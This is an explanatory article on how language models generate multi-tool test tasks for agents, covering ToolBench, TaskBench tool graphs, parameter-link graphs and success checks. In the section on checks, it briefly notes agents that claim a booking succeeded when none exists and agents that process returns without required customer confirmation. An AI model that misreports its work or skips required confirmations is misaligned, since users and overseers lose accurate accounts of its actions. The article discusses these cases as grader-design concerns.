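# Generating multi-tool requests to test language agents

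## What is a generated multi-tool task?

A language agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts by calling tools, which are other software such as a flight search, a calendar, or a shop's order database. A multi-tool task tests whether an agent can meet a request that requires several different tools. People wrote many of the early tasks by hand for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare agents. A generated task is one that a language model writes, usually from a list of the functions an agent can call.

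Suppose a user sends this request:

> Find the cheapest flight from Madrid to Vienna on 12 March 2027, put it in my calendar, and email the times to Ana Ruiz.

The agent has three functions. Their names come from a travel example in *server concepts*, part of the documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that connects language models to outside software. The flights and people here are fictional.

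| Function | Inputs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `searchFlights` | origin, destination, date | flight numbers, prices, departure and arrival times |
| `createCalendarEvent` | title, start, end | an identifier for the new event |
| `sendEmail` | to (a saved contact), subject, body | a confirmation |

The agent makes three calls:

1. `searchFlights(origin="MAD", destination="VIE", date="2027-03-12")` returns two flights. XY402 costs €118, leaves at 09:10 and lands at 12:00. XY418 costs €164.
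2. `createCalendarEvent(title="XY402 to Vienna", start="2027-03-12 09:10", end="2027-03-12 12:00")` returns an event identifier.
3. `sendEmail(to="Ana Ruiz", subject="Vienna flight", body="XY402 leaves at 09:10 and lands at 12:00.")` returns a confirmation.

The user supplied the cities, the date and Ana's name, but the agent had to get the times from the first call and use them in the other two. Afterwards, a checking program inspects the calendar and the outbox and disregards the agent's own claim to have finished. The agent passes if the calendar holds one new event from 09:10 to 12:00 and the outbox holds one message to Ana with both times.

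### Tools, APIs and servers

Each of these functions is a tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, defines tools as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify its surroundings. An API (application programming interface) is how one program lets others use it, and many tools are thin wrappers around one operation of a web service's API. Papers use "tool" and "API" loosely. For example, *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) calls a whole service with several APIs a "tool". A parameter is a named input, such as `date`, and an argument is the value the agent fills in, such as `2027-03-12`. The tool catalogue is the full set of tools, with their documentation, from which a builder makes tasks.

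An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Under the protocol's specification, a tool's definition contains a name, a description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters the tool expects. The protocol doesn't store information between calls. A server that maintains a shopping cart across calls should therefore return an identifier such as `basket_id` when it creates the cart, and the agent must include that identifier in later calls. These links determine which tools can sensibly follow one another. They can be hard to find in a tool catalogue because an output schema is optional, so an entry may list every input a tool needs without describing what the tool returns.

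### The parts of a task

A complete task has five parts:

- the request, in which a real or simulated user asks for something
- the tools that the agent may call, often more of them than the request needs
- the starting data, here the flight table, the calendar and Ana's contact entry as they stand before the agent begins
- the reference solution, meaning the calls, with their arguments, that the builder records as completing the task
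- the success check

A tool sequence is a reference solution with the arguments removed, such as search, then calendar, then email. The generator is the language model that writes a task, and the solver is the agent that attempts it.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) prints a full task from a customer-service benchmark whose requests people wrote by hand. The starting data include order #W2890441, which contains a blue steel water bottle priced at 54.04. A second language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return the bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The reference solution is a single call, `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order, the item and the payment card as arguments. It records only the call that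 changes the database and leaves out every lookup the agent needs.

A reference solution is useful before any agent attempts the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing one for each task, because a working solution proves that the task can be solved and that the graders accept a correct attempt.

### What the check looks at

A builder can judge the agent's final answer, the calls it made, or the state in which it left the data.

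For a question with a short factual answer, a program can compare the agent's reply with the expected text. Longer replies often go to a model judge, a language model prompted to grade a task or an answer. Anthropic describes such judges as flexible but more expensive than code, and says their grades can vary between runs and need calibrating against human graders. A more serious problem is that an answer is only the agent's report of what happened. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) also points out that answer matching rates two agents equal if they give the same answer, even if one of them made needless calls or invented facts along the way.

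Checking the calls means comparing tool names and arguments with the reference solution. A builder can do this without running any tools, which helps when the catalogue consists of outside services that cost money or break. *LOGIGEN* (2026) objects that the method treats calls as isolated events, although a payment changes an account balance and the new balance determines whether the next payment goes through. A strict comparison also marks some correct work as wrong. In the Vienna example, the agent could email Ana first and fill in the calendar second, with the same result. Anthropic's engineers found fixed sequences too rigid because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) uses one set of scores for the calls and a model judge for the final answer.

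A state check ignores the route. The builder runs the reference solution on the starting data, saves the result as the target state, and compares it with whatever the agent leaves behind. In τ-bench the score of an attempt is

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the target. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, which for Mei Davis means the strings "54.04" and "41.64". One zero fails the attempt. The second factor is there for a reason, since a request that only asks for information changes no data, and a state check alone would pass an agent that did nothing.

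A state check is reliable only if the task allows exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction does not name a payment method, the simulated customer may pick a different card each time, and the database will differ even if the agent made no mistake. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected every task with a low success rate. They also concede that an agent can get a full score while breaking the shop's policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. State checks can also fail good solutions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution.

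Even so, state checks are a good choice for long tasks, because the number of acceptable routes grows with the number of steps. *StateForge* (2026) uses them for 1,697 generated tasks that average 69 tool calls each. Where no real database exists, *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses one language model to infer the state from the calls so far and another to judge whether it matches the expected result. This allows state checks on simulated tools, but the result depends on two models being right, whereas τ-bench compares the states in code.

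### Why builders generate tasks

There are now too many tools for people to write test requests for all of them by hand. Stein counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that the official registry listed 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 only 39 days earlier. Afsar drew 400 locally installable servers at random and got only 195 to start. The median server that started offered eight tools.

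*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists 2,797 tools in MCP-Zero and 11,536 in MCP-Flow, two recent resources. Even the smaller set allows about 22 billion ordered sequences of three different tools. Nearly all of these sequences make no sense, so a person or program has to select the ones that do for a benchmark.

Writing a task by hand is slow because it takes more than writing the request, which is the easy part. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Matter of TASTE* that the task writer must also set up the data, derive the correct calls and verify that they lead to the target state. The two customer-service domains of τ-bench contain 165 tasks in total.

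Agents then get better at the tasks. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones. Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% to 94% on a corrected version of *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. The task sets differ, so the gap is not a clean measure of progress, but a test on which most agents score above 80% leaves little room to distinguish them. Task creation for τ²-Bench was already partly automated. A program assembles the tasks from small hand-made components, which guarantees that each task is checkable but limits the tasks to what the components can express. A language model that writes tasks is not limited in this way, but its tasks are not guaranteed to be checkable.

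### Origins

Having a model write its own exercises predates tool use. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used the method to produce training data. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, showed GPT-3 eight examples at a time, asked for new ones, and kept an instruction only if its word overlap with every earlier one stayed below a set threshold. This produced 52,445 instructions. In a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 54% had a valid instruction, input and output. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *API-Bank*, applied this approach to tools. Their engineers spent 98 person-days building 73 APIs, and human annotators wrote the test dialogues at $8 each. For training data, they first put every requirement into one prompt, and found 5% of ChatGPT's output and 25% of GPT-4's usable. They then split the job among five prompted models. The first four generated, in turn,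 a subject area, its APIs, a request, and the calls with their results. The fifth checked the finished items and rejected 35% of them. The cost fell to $0.10 per dialogue. Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ToolAlpaca*, likewise simulated the tools. Models played the user, the assistant and the software, so no real API had to run. This produced 3,938 worked examples over 426 tools. A human reviewer judged 88 of 100 sampled requests solvable, though 2,512 of the examples needed only one function call.

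### How a generated task set fails

Some generated tasks are unsolvable. For example, the generator may write the Vienna request when the flight table has no departures on 12 March or the address book has no Ana Ruiz. These broken tasks are easy to miss because an agent scores zero on them, just as it might on a hard task. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

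Other tasks work but do not sound like anything a person would ask. A generator that is given the tool documentation may write "search flights with origin MAD and destination VIE, then create a calendar event", which gives the solver the plan it was supposed to work out. It may also combine tools that share no purpose, as in a single request for a flight, a currency conversion and a random fact about cats.

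A set of tasks can also be repetitive. If a hundred requests each ask for a flight, a calendar entry and an email, and only the cities change, they all test the same tool sequence, and a high score on them is evidence about a single routine. Raw counts hide this repetition. In version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, Afsar found 8,726 tool records in the files examined but only 2,724 distinct ones. Much of this duplication is harmless, since many tasks may share a tool, but the larger number doesn't measure how much of a tool catalogue the tasks use.

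## How does a language model write a request from a list of APIs?

To build ToolBench, the data set behind their *ToolLLM* paper, Qin and colleagues drew a handful of APIs from a catalogue, gave the documentation to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k), and had it make up requests that would need those APIs. A person writing a test request usually works in the opposite direction, starting from something a user might want and then looking for tools that can do it. A builder who starts from the APIs knows which ones should serve a request before any agent has tried it, and can cover APIs that nobody would think to write requests for. The drawback is that ChatGPT has to find a purpose for whatever APIs it receives. Qin and colleagues wanted the requests mainly as training data, but they published the full method, including the prompt, and researchers were still training models on the results in 2026.

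### The catalogue

The APIs came from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish web services for other developers. Each ToolBench "tool" is one such service. A film service, for example, has one API that lists genres and another that searches by title. For each API, Qin and colleagues downloaded the name, the description, the required and optional parameters, sample code and an example response.

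The first download contained 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs. Many of these did not work, so the team called each API and discarded the ones that failed. They then looked at a sample response from each of the rest and discarded any API that was consistently slow or returned an error message or the source code of a web page instead of data. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, a little under a third of the original number.

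Passing these tests shows only that an API worked at the time. When *StableToolBench* (2024) scanned the same catalogue again, using calls written by GPT-4 Turbo, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) attributes unusable tools in data sets of this kind to frequent interface changes.

An API can also work but do nothing that a user would ask an assistant for. The sample documentation that Qin and colleagues print with their prompt is for EntreAPI Faker, a service that generates dummy data for software developers. Its ten APIs return things like a random longitude, a random true-or-false value and a random gender. It is hard to imagine a user who needs several of these in one message, but ChatGPT has to invent ten such requests. The documentation also contains mistakes, such as describing the parameters of the longitude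 API as limits on latitude. ChatGPT has only the documentation, so it cannot check what the API really does.

### Drawing the sample

For single-tool requests, Qin and colleagues went through the catalogue one tool at a time and had ChatGPT write requests that combined several of that tool's APIs. Requests for several tools are harder to generate. Drawing the tools at random from the whole catalogue works badly because few services on RapidAPI are related.

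RapidAPI sorts its APIs into 49 broad categories, such as sports, finance and weather. If the categories were all the same size, three tools drawn at random would all come from the same category about once in 2,400 draws. The real categories differ in size, so matches are more common than that, but a typical draw would still be a mix such as a weather service, a share-price feed and a list of football results. ChatGPT will write a request for such a set if instructed to, but the request will combine three unrelated tasks, and completing it is little evidence that an agent can plan.

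The remedy was to use the marketplace's own labels. Qin and colleagues drew two to five tools at random from a single category, and took at most three APIs from each, so a sample never held more than 15 APIs. They did the same with RapidAPI's collections, of which there are more than 500. A collection groups APIs that share some characteristic, and its members may come from different categories. After filtering, the three groups had these sizes:

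| Group | What ChatGPT received | Requests kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool | one tool and its APIs | 87,413 |
| Several tools, same category | 2 to 5 tools, at most 3 APIs from each | 84,815 |
| Several tools, same collection | 2 to 5 tools, at most 3 APIs from each | 25,251 |

The total is 197,479, and about 56% of the requests come from multi-tool samples.

Labels are an easy but rough fix. One of the collections is called "Chinese APIs", but two services can both be Chinese even if no user would need them together. Labels also don't show whether one tool's output can serve as another's input. Later builders record this in a tool graph, a network whose links show which tools can feed or follow others.

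### The rules in the prompt

The prompt has four parts: a description of the job, three worked examples, the documentation of the sampled APIs, and a closing list of requirements. If S is the set of sampled APIs, then one call to ChatGPT should return ten pairs

(Q₁, R₁), (Q₂, R₂), …, (Q₁₀, R₁₀), with every Rᵢ ⊆ S

where Q is a request and R is the list of APIs that ChatGPT considers relevant to it. Qin and colleagues print the rules for these pairs without giving reasons for most of them, but the failure behind each rule is usually easy to guess.

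Each call to ChatGPT asks for ten requests, which saves money because it processes the long documentation once instead of ten times. It also keeps the earlier requests in ChatGPT's context while it writes the later ones. Without further instruction, ChatGPT would probably keep using the two or three APIs that are easiest to write about, so the prompt has a rule that different requests should share as few APIs as possible. Some overlap is unavoidable, because each request must use two to five APIs. Ten requests therefore need at least 20 API uses, and a multi-tool sample has at most 15 APIs.

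The first seven requests in a batch should be very specific. The last three should be long and describe a complicated situation in which all the sampled APIs are useful. This presumably keeps the requests from all having the same length and difficulty. The closing requirements add shallower variety, since ChatGPT could meet them all using the same two APIs every time. The requests should include commands, statements and questions, vary between polite and blunt, and be made on behalf of the user, friends, family or a company. Each should have at least 30 words.

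The rule for the long requests also conflicts with the limit of five APIs per request, since a sample may contain 15. The requests seem to follow the limit. *ToolSearcher* (2026), which trains a model to pick tools from ToolBench's catalogue, uses a filtered set of 14,418 of the requests, which list 2.18 APIs on average and never more than five. Even the group drawn from collections averages only 2.56.

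**Think of a combination of APIs first, then write.** Without this rule, ChatGPT might invent an appealing story and attach APIs to it afterwards, and the story might need only one of them, or something that none of them does. The rule is sensible, but the output format does little to support it, because it has no field for the thinking and puts each request before its list of APIs. ChatGPT writes in order, so unless it wrote out a plan before the first request, it finished each request before naming the APIs. Later prompts make the planning explicit. *TOUCAN* (2025), which generates tasks for real MCP servers, has the model briefly analyze the server's tools and name the ones it is targeting.

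**The request must include every required parameter.** A flight search cannot run without a date, for example, and ToolBench has no simulated user for the solver to ask. A request that lacks a required input is therefore unsolvable, or solvable only by guessing. ChatGPT must also supply the parameters directly instead of asking for them. This rule seems meant to stop it from writing as the assistant, with questions such as "Which city are you leaving from?"

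**The model must invent exact values.** ChatGPT should name a road and a district instead of writing "an address". It should replace "a product" with milk, a pan or a blue blanket, and "my company" with a made-up company name. A vague phrase leaves the solver with nothing to put into the call. *SING* (2026) has a similar rule in its prompt for MCP tools, which bans fillers such as "xxx" and asks for "realistic but fictional data". It also has the model write the arguments beside each request, so a program can check them against the tool's input schema. ToolBench's format records only API names, so a program can't run the same check on its requests. Even an exact value may not match anything in the starting data.

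A request should never ask which API to use, because the solver could answer from the documentation without calling anything. ChatGPT should describe a need instead. The closing requirements also tell it to try not to specify the API in the request, because a solver given the name no longer has to choose.

ChatGPT did not always comply, and *ToolSearcher* had to remove ToolBench requests that contained API names, since they revealed the answer. A request can also reveal its tools without naming them, by using words from their documentation. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrieval Bridge*, had GPT-4o rewrite ToolBench's requests in vaguer, more everyday language. They then searched the catalogue with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and its ranking score fell by up to 50.39%. The score of a search model that Qin and colleagues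 had trained on ToolBench fell by up to 30.72%.

I would not put all of that down to leaked vocabulary, however natural the reading.

In one of the sample rewrites that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate, the original request is for statistics on players of Dota 2 and World of Tanks, and the vaguer version replaces both names with "popular games". A real user who wanted Dota 2 figures would name the game. The rewriting removed the wording that made the search too easy, but it also removed some information that any search would need.

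### The seed examples

Qin and colleagues wrote the worked examples, which they call seeds, by hand: 12 for single-tool requests and 36 for multi-tool requests. The paper prints two of them, each with a list of APIs, four finished requests, and the relevant APIs for each request. Every prompt contains three seeds drawn at random. If every prompt had contained the same three, ChatGPT would probably have copied their themes and sentence patterns into thousands of requests. The prompt also forbids ChatGPT to use the APIs in the examples.

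ChatGPT imitates the seed examples as well as following the rules, so a fault in a seed can spread to the requests it writes. The printed multi-tool seed covers four services: quotations for entrepreneurs, random words, a news feed and a table of chemical elements. In one of its requests, a user planning a surprise birthday party wants random words as themes, news about party trends, and details of local hotels, but none of the four services provides hotel details. Another request mentions "my esteemed company", although the rules require an invented name in place of such phrases. A third combines cricket articles about the health benefits of sport with a question about which chemical elements are associated with exercise. The connection between the tools is forced, even though a human wrote the request.

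The printed single-tool seed uses a service that draws pictures and lettering out of keyboard characters. Two of its APIs are `figlet`, which draws the lettering, and `list figlet styles`. One request is to retrieve the available figlet styles and then use them to draw three words. One call uses the result of another, but the request gives the order of the steps and nearly names the APIs.

### One automatic filter

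ChatGPT sometimes lists an API that does not exist or was not in the sample. A program catches this by checking that every API in R also appears in S, and Qin and colleagues dropped the requests that failed. The check takes very little compute and needs no judgement.

This check covers only the list of APIs, not the request. The birthday request would pass because its list contains one random-word API and two news APIs, all genuine, even though the list doesn't mention the hotels. A request that needs only one of its three listed APIs would also pass. This stage produces a request and a set of API names, but no arguments, reference solution or expected answer. Qin and colleagues left the solution to a separate search in which ChatGPT tried real calls.

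### The cat named after Kobe

The task description in the multi-tool prompt includes an example request to show ChatGPT how to combine three services. In it, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party to celebrate its birth. The user asks for cat facts and NBA news to inspire the name, and for a hotel near home for the party. The prompt lists seven APIs for this request by name only, so their inputs are partly a guess.

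| Words in the request | Service | APIs available | Value supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "some cat facts" | `cat-facts` | all facts, or one random fact | none, and probably none needed |
| "NBA news" | `nba_news` | all news, or news from one source | none, which is enough for all news |
| "a proper hotel around my house in Houston Downtown" | `hotels` | location search, list of properties, details of a property | Houston Downtown |

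The newborn cat, the name Kobe and the party are there to give one person a reason to want all three things, but they do not supply a value to any call. The reason is weak, because the user wants cat facts as inspiration for a name they have already chosen.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) represents a solution as G = (C, E), where C is the set of calls and E is the set of links in which the output of one call becomes an input of another. In the cat example, with one call to each service, C has three members and E is empty. The agent can make the calls in any order or all at once, and if the cat service is down, the other two calls don't change. In the Vienna example, C also has three members, but E has two links, because the calendar and email calls both use the output of the flight search.

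The hotel service in the cat example may itself require a short chain of calls. Booking.com's guide *search for available properties* covers a different API, but it shows how such a service can work. A search within a city uses the city's numerical identifier, which the agent may first have to look up with another call. If the hotel service works like this, the agent would search for the location, use the result to list properties, and perhaps use that list to fetch the details of one hotel. The hotel, news and cat fact calls would still not depend on one another. Booking.com's search also requires arrival and departure dates. The cat request gives no dates, and "around my house" is not an address, so the example may break the rule about required parameters that follows it in the prompt.

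A small change would make the services depend on each other. If the user wanted a hotel in Houston for the night of the next NBA game there, the agent would have to find the date in the news before it could search for a room. But the rule about parameters, which protects against missing information, discourages requests in which one tool needs information from another. The hotel search requires a date, so a generator that follows the rule writes the date into the request, and the agent no longer needs to get it from the news.

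The finished data fit this explanation but don't prove it. *ToolSearcher* reports that most tool combinations in its ToolBench training data are parallel rather than sequential, even when the tools come from different categories. Sparse connections between RapidAPI's services would produce the same pattern and probably contributed to it.

*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) changes the instructions so that each request needs a chain of API calls. The model receives one provider's APIs and records of earlier calls, which show common call orders and how data moved between the APIs. It picks three APIs that clearly depend on one another, such as one that retrieves data and one that transforms it. It then briefly analyzes how they interact before writing a single natural-sounding request that needs all three in the right order. Because all three come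 from the same provider, the calls are linked, unlike those in the cat example, but the requests don't combine unrelated services as that example does.

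## How are tools chosen that belong together?

Qin and colleagues sampled tools using marketplace labels, which mostly group tools by topic. Within a topic, one tool's output is often no use as input to another. Three weather services may all take a city and return a forecast, but no sensible request needs the forecast from one as input to the next. The flight search and the calendar in the Vienna example do form a chain, but they would be in different categories. Builders who want linked calls therefore sample from a tool graph instead.

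### What a tool graph contains

Shen, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TaskBench*, define a tool graph as

G = (T, D)

where T = {t₁, t₂, …, tₙ} is the set of tools and D is the set of dependencies, each an ordered pair of tools. Drawn as an arrow, a → b means that tool b depends on tool a. A graph of n tools has room for n(n − 1) links, because two tools can have a link in each direction. The three tools of the Vienna example allow six links, of which the solution uses two. The graph covers a whole catalogue, so any one solution follows only a few of its links.

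Shen and colleagues link tools in two ways. A resource link from tool a to tool b means that a's output type matches b's input type, as when one tool returns an image and the other accepts one. A program can find these links by comparing the documentation of the two tools. A temporal link means that b may come after a, even if no data passes between them, as when a user books a flight and then orders a taxi.

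Temporal links can be strict or loose. *ToolVerse* (2026) has a language model draw a link only if the second tool can't be called until the first has been, and then removes links that form a loop, since no order of calls could satisfy them. Shen and colleagues allow a temporal link between any two tools.

### TaskBench's three graphs

| Graph | Tools | Links | Share of possible links | Kind of link |
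|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 | 225 | 44% | resource |
| Multimedia | 40 | 449 | 29% | resource |
| Daily Life | 40 | 1,560 | 100% | mainly temporal |

The Hugging Face tools are jobs for AI models, such as translation or image classification, and are named after the platform that hosts the models. The multimedia tools include file downloaders and audio and video editors. Both graphs are dense because their tools exchange only a few types of data, mostly text, images, audio and video. A tool that returns text therefore links to every other tool that accepts text.

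The Daily Life tools are 40 APIs, such as `book_flight` and `do_tax_return`, that Shen and colleagues documented but did not implement. The graph has 1,560 links, which equals 40 × 39, so every tool links to every other tool in both directions. For example, `do_tax_return` links to `order_food_delivery` just as `book_flight` links to `book_hotel`. Drawing a chain from this graph is the same as drawing tools at random and putting them in a random order, so the graph cannot separate related tools from unrelated ones.

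The full graph also distorts later results that use it as a reference. In *UniToolBench*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model about each pair of tools, compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", and kept the links above a threshold. On the Hugging Face graph, 81% of the predicted links were correct and the model found 75% of the true ones. The figures were 85% and 77% on the multimedia graph, and 99% and 98% on Daily Life. Guo and colleagues attribute the Daily Life scores to the consistent structure of the data, but that graph links every pair of different tools, so a program that did the same without reading anything would score 100% on both measures.

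### From a sampled graph to a request

To start a task, Shen and colleagues draw a small part of the graph:

Sample(G, mode, size) → Gₛ

The size is the number of tools, from one to ten. The mode is a single node, a chain, or a directed acyclic graph, which has no loops but lets a tool use results from several others or supply results to several others. The sampler draws single nodes, chains, and directed acyclic graphs in the ratio 3:7:8. Although the sampler draws single nodes least often, 2,059 of the 6,281 multimedia tasks that passed the automatic checks use one tool, while 2,593 use three or four.

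GPT-4 then works backwards from the sampled graph to a request, which Shen and colleagues call back-instruct. They describe it as two steps:

BackInstruct₁(Gₛ) → I

BackInstruct₂(Gₛ, I) → {P, Ḡ}

GPT-4 first writes the request I. It then writes P, a list of the solution steps in words, and Ḡ, the reference solution. Ḡ is the sampled graph Gₛ with arguments filled in, which is necessary because Gₛ contains only tool names and links. In practice a single prompt covers both stages, and its output format puts the list of steps before the request. The prompt requires a practical request that contains everything the solver needs. It also requires one step per tool, a single use of each tool, and stock file names such as `example.jpg`.

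One of the published multimedia tasks has this chain:

Audio Downloader → Audio Noise Reduction → Audio Effects → Audio Splicer

In the request, the user wants a recording downloaded from a given web address, its background noise reduced, and a reverb effect added with the instruction "reverb 50%". The result should then be combined with the file `example.wav`. The arguments come from these places:

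| Tool | Inputs | Source of each input |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Downloader | web address | the request |
| Audio Noise Reduction | audio | Audio Downloader |
| Audio Effects | audio, text | Audio Noise Reduction; the request |
| Audio Splicer | audio, audio | Audio Effects; the request |

The links supply three of the six inputs, and GPT-4 had to make up the other three. The calls depend on one another, unlike those in ToolBench's cat example. But the request describes the chain in order, with one clause per tool, so the solver has little planning to do.

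### Critics and human review

Two automatic checks compare each task with the graph it came from. In the first, GPT-4 acts as a strict teacher and judges, in the same output as the task, whether the solution would run and whether it has exactly the sampled tools and links. In the second, a simple program compares the tools and links directly. Human experts then revise and filter the data.

| | Hugging Face | Multimedia | Daily Life |
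|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 12,217 | 8,904 | 7,150 |
| Passed the GPT-4 critic | 9,042 (74%) | 6,959 (78%) | 5,694 (80%) |
| Passed the program | 10,289 (84%) | 7,363 (83%) | 6,271 (88%) |
| Passed both | 8,456 (69%) | 6,281 (71%) | 5,432 (76%) |
| Kept after human review | 7,546 (62%) | 5,584 (63%) | 4,320 (60%) |

The critics were most lenient on Daily Life, where the human experts were strictest. If the experts saw only tasks that had passed both critics, they removed 20% of the Daily Life tasks and 11% of the tasks in each of the other sets. A graph that links everything would produce this pattern. The program can't reject a task for combining a tax return with a pizza, because the graph links them, but a human reviewer can. Shen and colleagues don't give the reasons for the rejections, so this explanation is a guess.

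In a separate check of 148 samples, their labelling team found faults in 18, or about 12%. The most common faults were wrong links between tools or tools in the wrong order.

### What the human ratings compared

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the graph improved the requests. Three experts rated 50 samples from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Naturalness | Complexity | Alignment | Overall |
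|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tools, links shown | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 3.85 |
| Sampled tools, links not shown | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 3.44 |
| GPT-4 chose the tools | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 | 2.61 |

Alignment (how well the solution fulfils the request) hardly differs. The graph's advantage is in the other two columns, and both need careful interpretation.

The second row differs from the first only in that GPT-4's prompt left out the list of links. The tools still came from a sampled part of the graph. The difference of 0.41 points therefore measures the benefit of showing the links to the generator. Testing whether it helps to choose linked tools at all would require a fourth row, with tools drawn regardless of the graph.

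In the third row, GPT-4 chose its own tools from the whole catalogue. The complexity rating depends partly on the number of tools and the links between them. The sampler fixes both in advance, but a model choosing freely can use few tools with few links. The naturalness rubric also considers how typical the dependencies between tools are, so a plain request with few dependencies may lose points there too. The result is still good evidence that GPT-4 did not produce rich combinations when it chose freely.

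Choosing only the most likely links may have the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues search their predicted graph for the paths with the highest total confidence. Human experts rated the resulting cross-domain requests 4.45 for naturalness but only 2.12 for complexity. These scores aren't directly comparable with TaskBench's because the raters were different.

### Links between parameters

A link between two whole tools doesn't show which output goes into which input. For instance, Audio Splicer needs two recordings, but its link from Audio Effects accounts for only one. *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) builds graphs in which each link joins one output of an API to one input of another.

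Lee and colleagues used two catalogues. One extends a benchmark called NESTful and has 93 web APIs from RapidAPI, and the other has the 457 APIs of AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. Together they allow about 2.2 million pairs of an output and an input, too many to label by hand. Lee and colleagues first removed pairs with incompatible types and, in NESTful, pairs from unrelated subject areas. They then removed pairs whose names and descriptions had little in common, and finally those that GPT-4o mini scored as irrelevant. This left 3,066 pairs in NESTful and 48,757 in AppWorld. They checked 100 discarded pairs from each catalogue and found none that a developer would use.

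Two experienced software developers labelled the rest by judging whether the output always, sometimes or never provides what the input needs, and whether a user would naturally make the connection. The second criterion rules out links that work but make no sense. For example, resetting a password requires the user's own email address, and a search for friends returns email addresses, but nobody would look up their own address that way.

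- A strong link always works and is natural, such as an access token from a shop's login that the shop's order page requires.
- A weak link is natural but works only sometimes, such as the text of a note that may or may not contain an email address.
- All other pairs have no link.

The developers at first disagreed on 28% of the NESTful pairs and 19% of the AppWorld pairs, and settled these disagreements by discussion. In the end, only 0.7% of all possible pairs in NESTful and 1.7% in AppWorld had a link of either kind. Between whole APIs, 64% of the links in NESTful and 76% in AppWorld connect different domains, so sampling within a single domain would miss these links.

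Language models were poor at finding these links without training for the task. Lee and colleagues gave them the documentation and asked them to choose one of the three labels. GPT-4.1 scored 70.0% on NESTful and 47.7% on AppWorld, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.0% and 30.0%, where guessing would get 33%. The filters had already removed the easy pairs from the test sets, and newer models may do better. Training on the developers' labels raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AppWorld from 50.3% to 94.7%, but only to 66.3% when the training labels came from NESTful.

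The next experiment tested whether a better graph helps a model choose tools for a request. GPT-4o mini received 15 to 25 APIs and had to pick sets of three to five that formed a given pattern. The table shows the share of correct sets for a chain of three APIs.

| Information given to GPT-4o mini | NESTful | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 58.2% | 41.2% |
| Plus links predicted by a trained model | 86.4% | 71.8% |
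| Plus the developers' links | 90.2% | 81.2% |

The result in the last row is inflated because the developers' links were also the answer key. The middle row is a fairer test and still shows a large gain. Harder patterns remained difficult even with the answer key, and precision reached only 17.4% and 23.4% for five APIs in which several feed into one. The experiment shows that graphs help a model choose tools that fit together, but it ended before any requests were written, so it didn't test whether the requests get better.

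*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) uses parameters in the sampling itself. A language model first sorts the inputs into those a user could supply, such as a city, and those only another tool can supply, such as a `hotel_id`. Before the sampler adds a tool, it checks every required input. If the user could not supply a value and no earlier tool returns it, the sampler follows the links backwards to a tool that does, and checks that tool's inputs in the same way. For example, it would add `get_hotel_list` before `book_hotel`. Following the links without this check can leave such an input unfilled, and the generator would then have to invent an identifier.

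### Links by similarity

Hand labelling is not practical for a catalogue the size of ToolBench's. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFlow*, link its tools automatically by comparing the names and descriptions of their parameters. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the descriptions are. Two tools get a link if

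- an input of one and an input of the other have a similarity above 0.82, or
- an output of one and an input of the other do.

The sampler starts at a random tool, moves to a random neighbour, and continues until it has enough different tools.

Only the second condition concerns chaining. The first links `book_flight` and `get_weather` because both take a place as input. Travellers often want both, but neither tool uses the other's output. ToolFlow's graph therefore links some tools because they can be chained and others because they suit the same occasion.

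Wang, Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of the graph by generating 8,000 dialogues with it and 8,000 with randomly drawn tools, then training Llama-3.1-8B on each set. Both sets in the table also used a planning step, in which a model outlines the dialogue before writing it.

| | Graph | Random tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in the dialogues | 21,069 | 18,117 |
| Variety of three-word sequences | 0.49 | 0.34 |
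| Naturalness, rated by GPT-4 | 3.72 | 3.51 |
| Coherence, rated by GPT-4 | 3.91 | 3.88 |
| Trained model on the Berkeley leaderboard | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Trained model on API-Bank | 62.1% | 58.9% |
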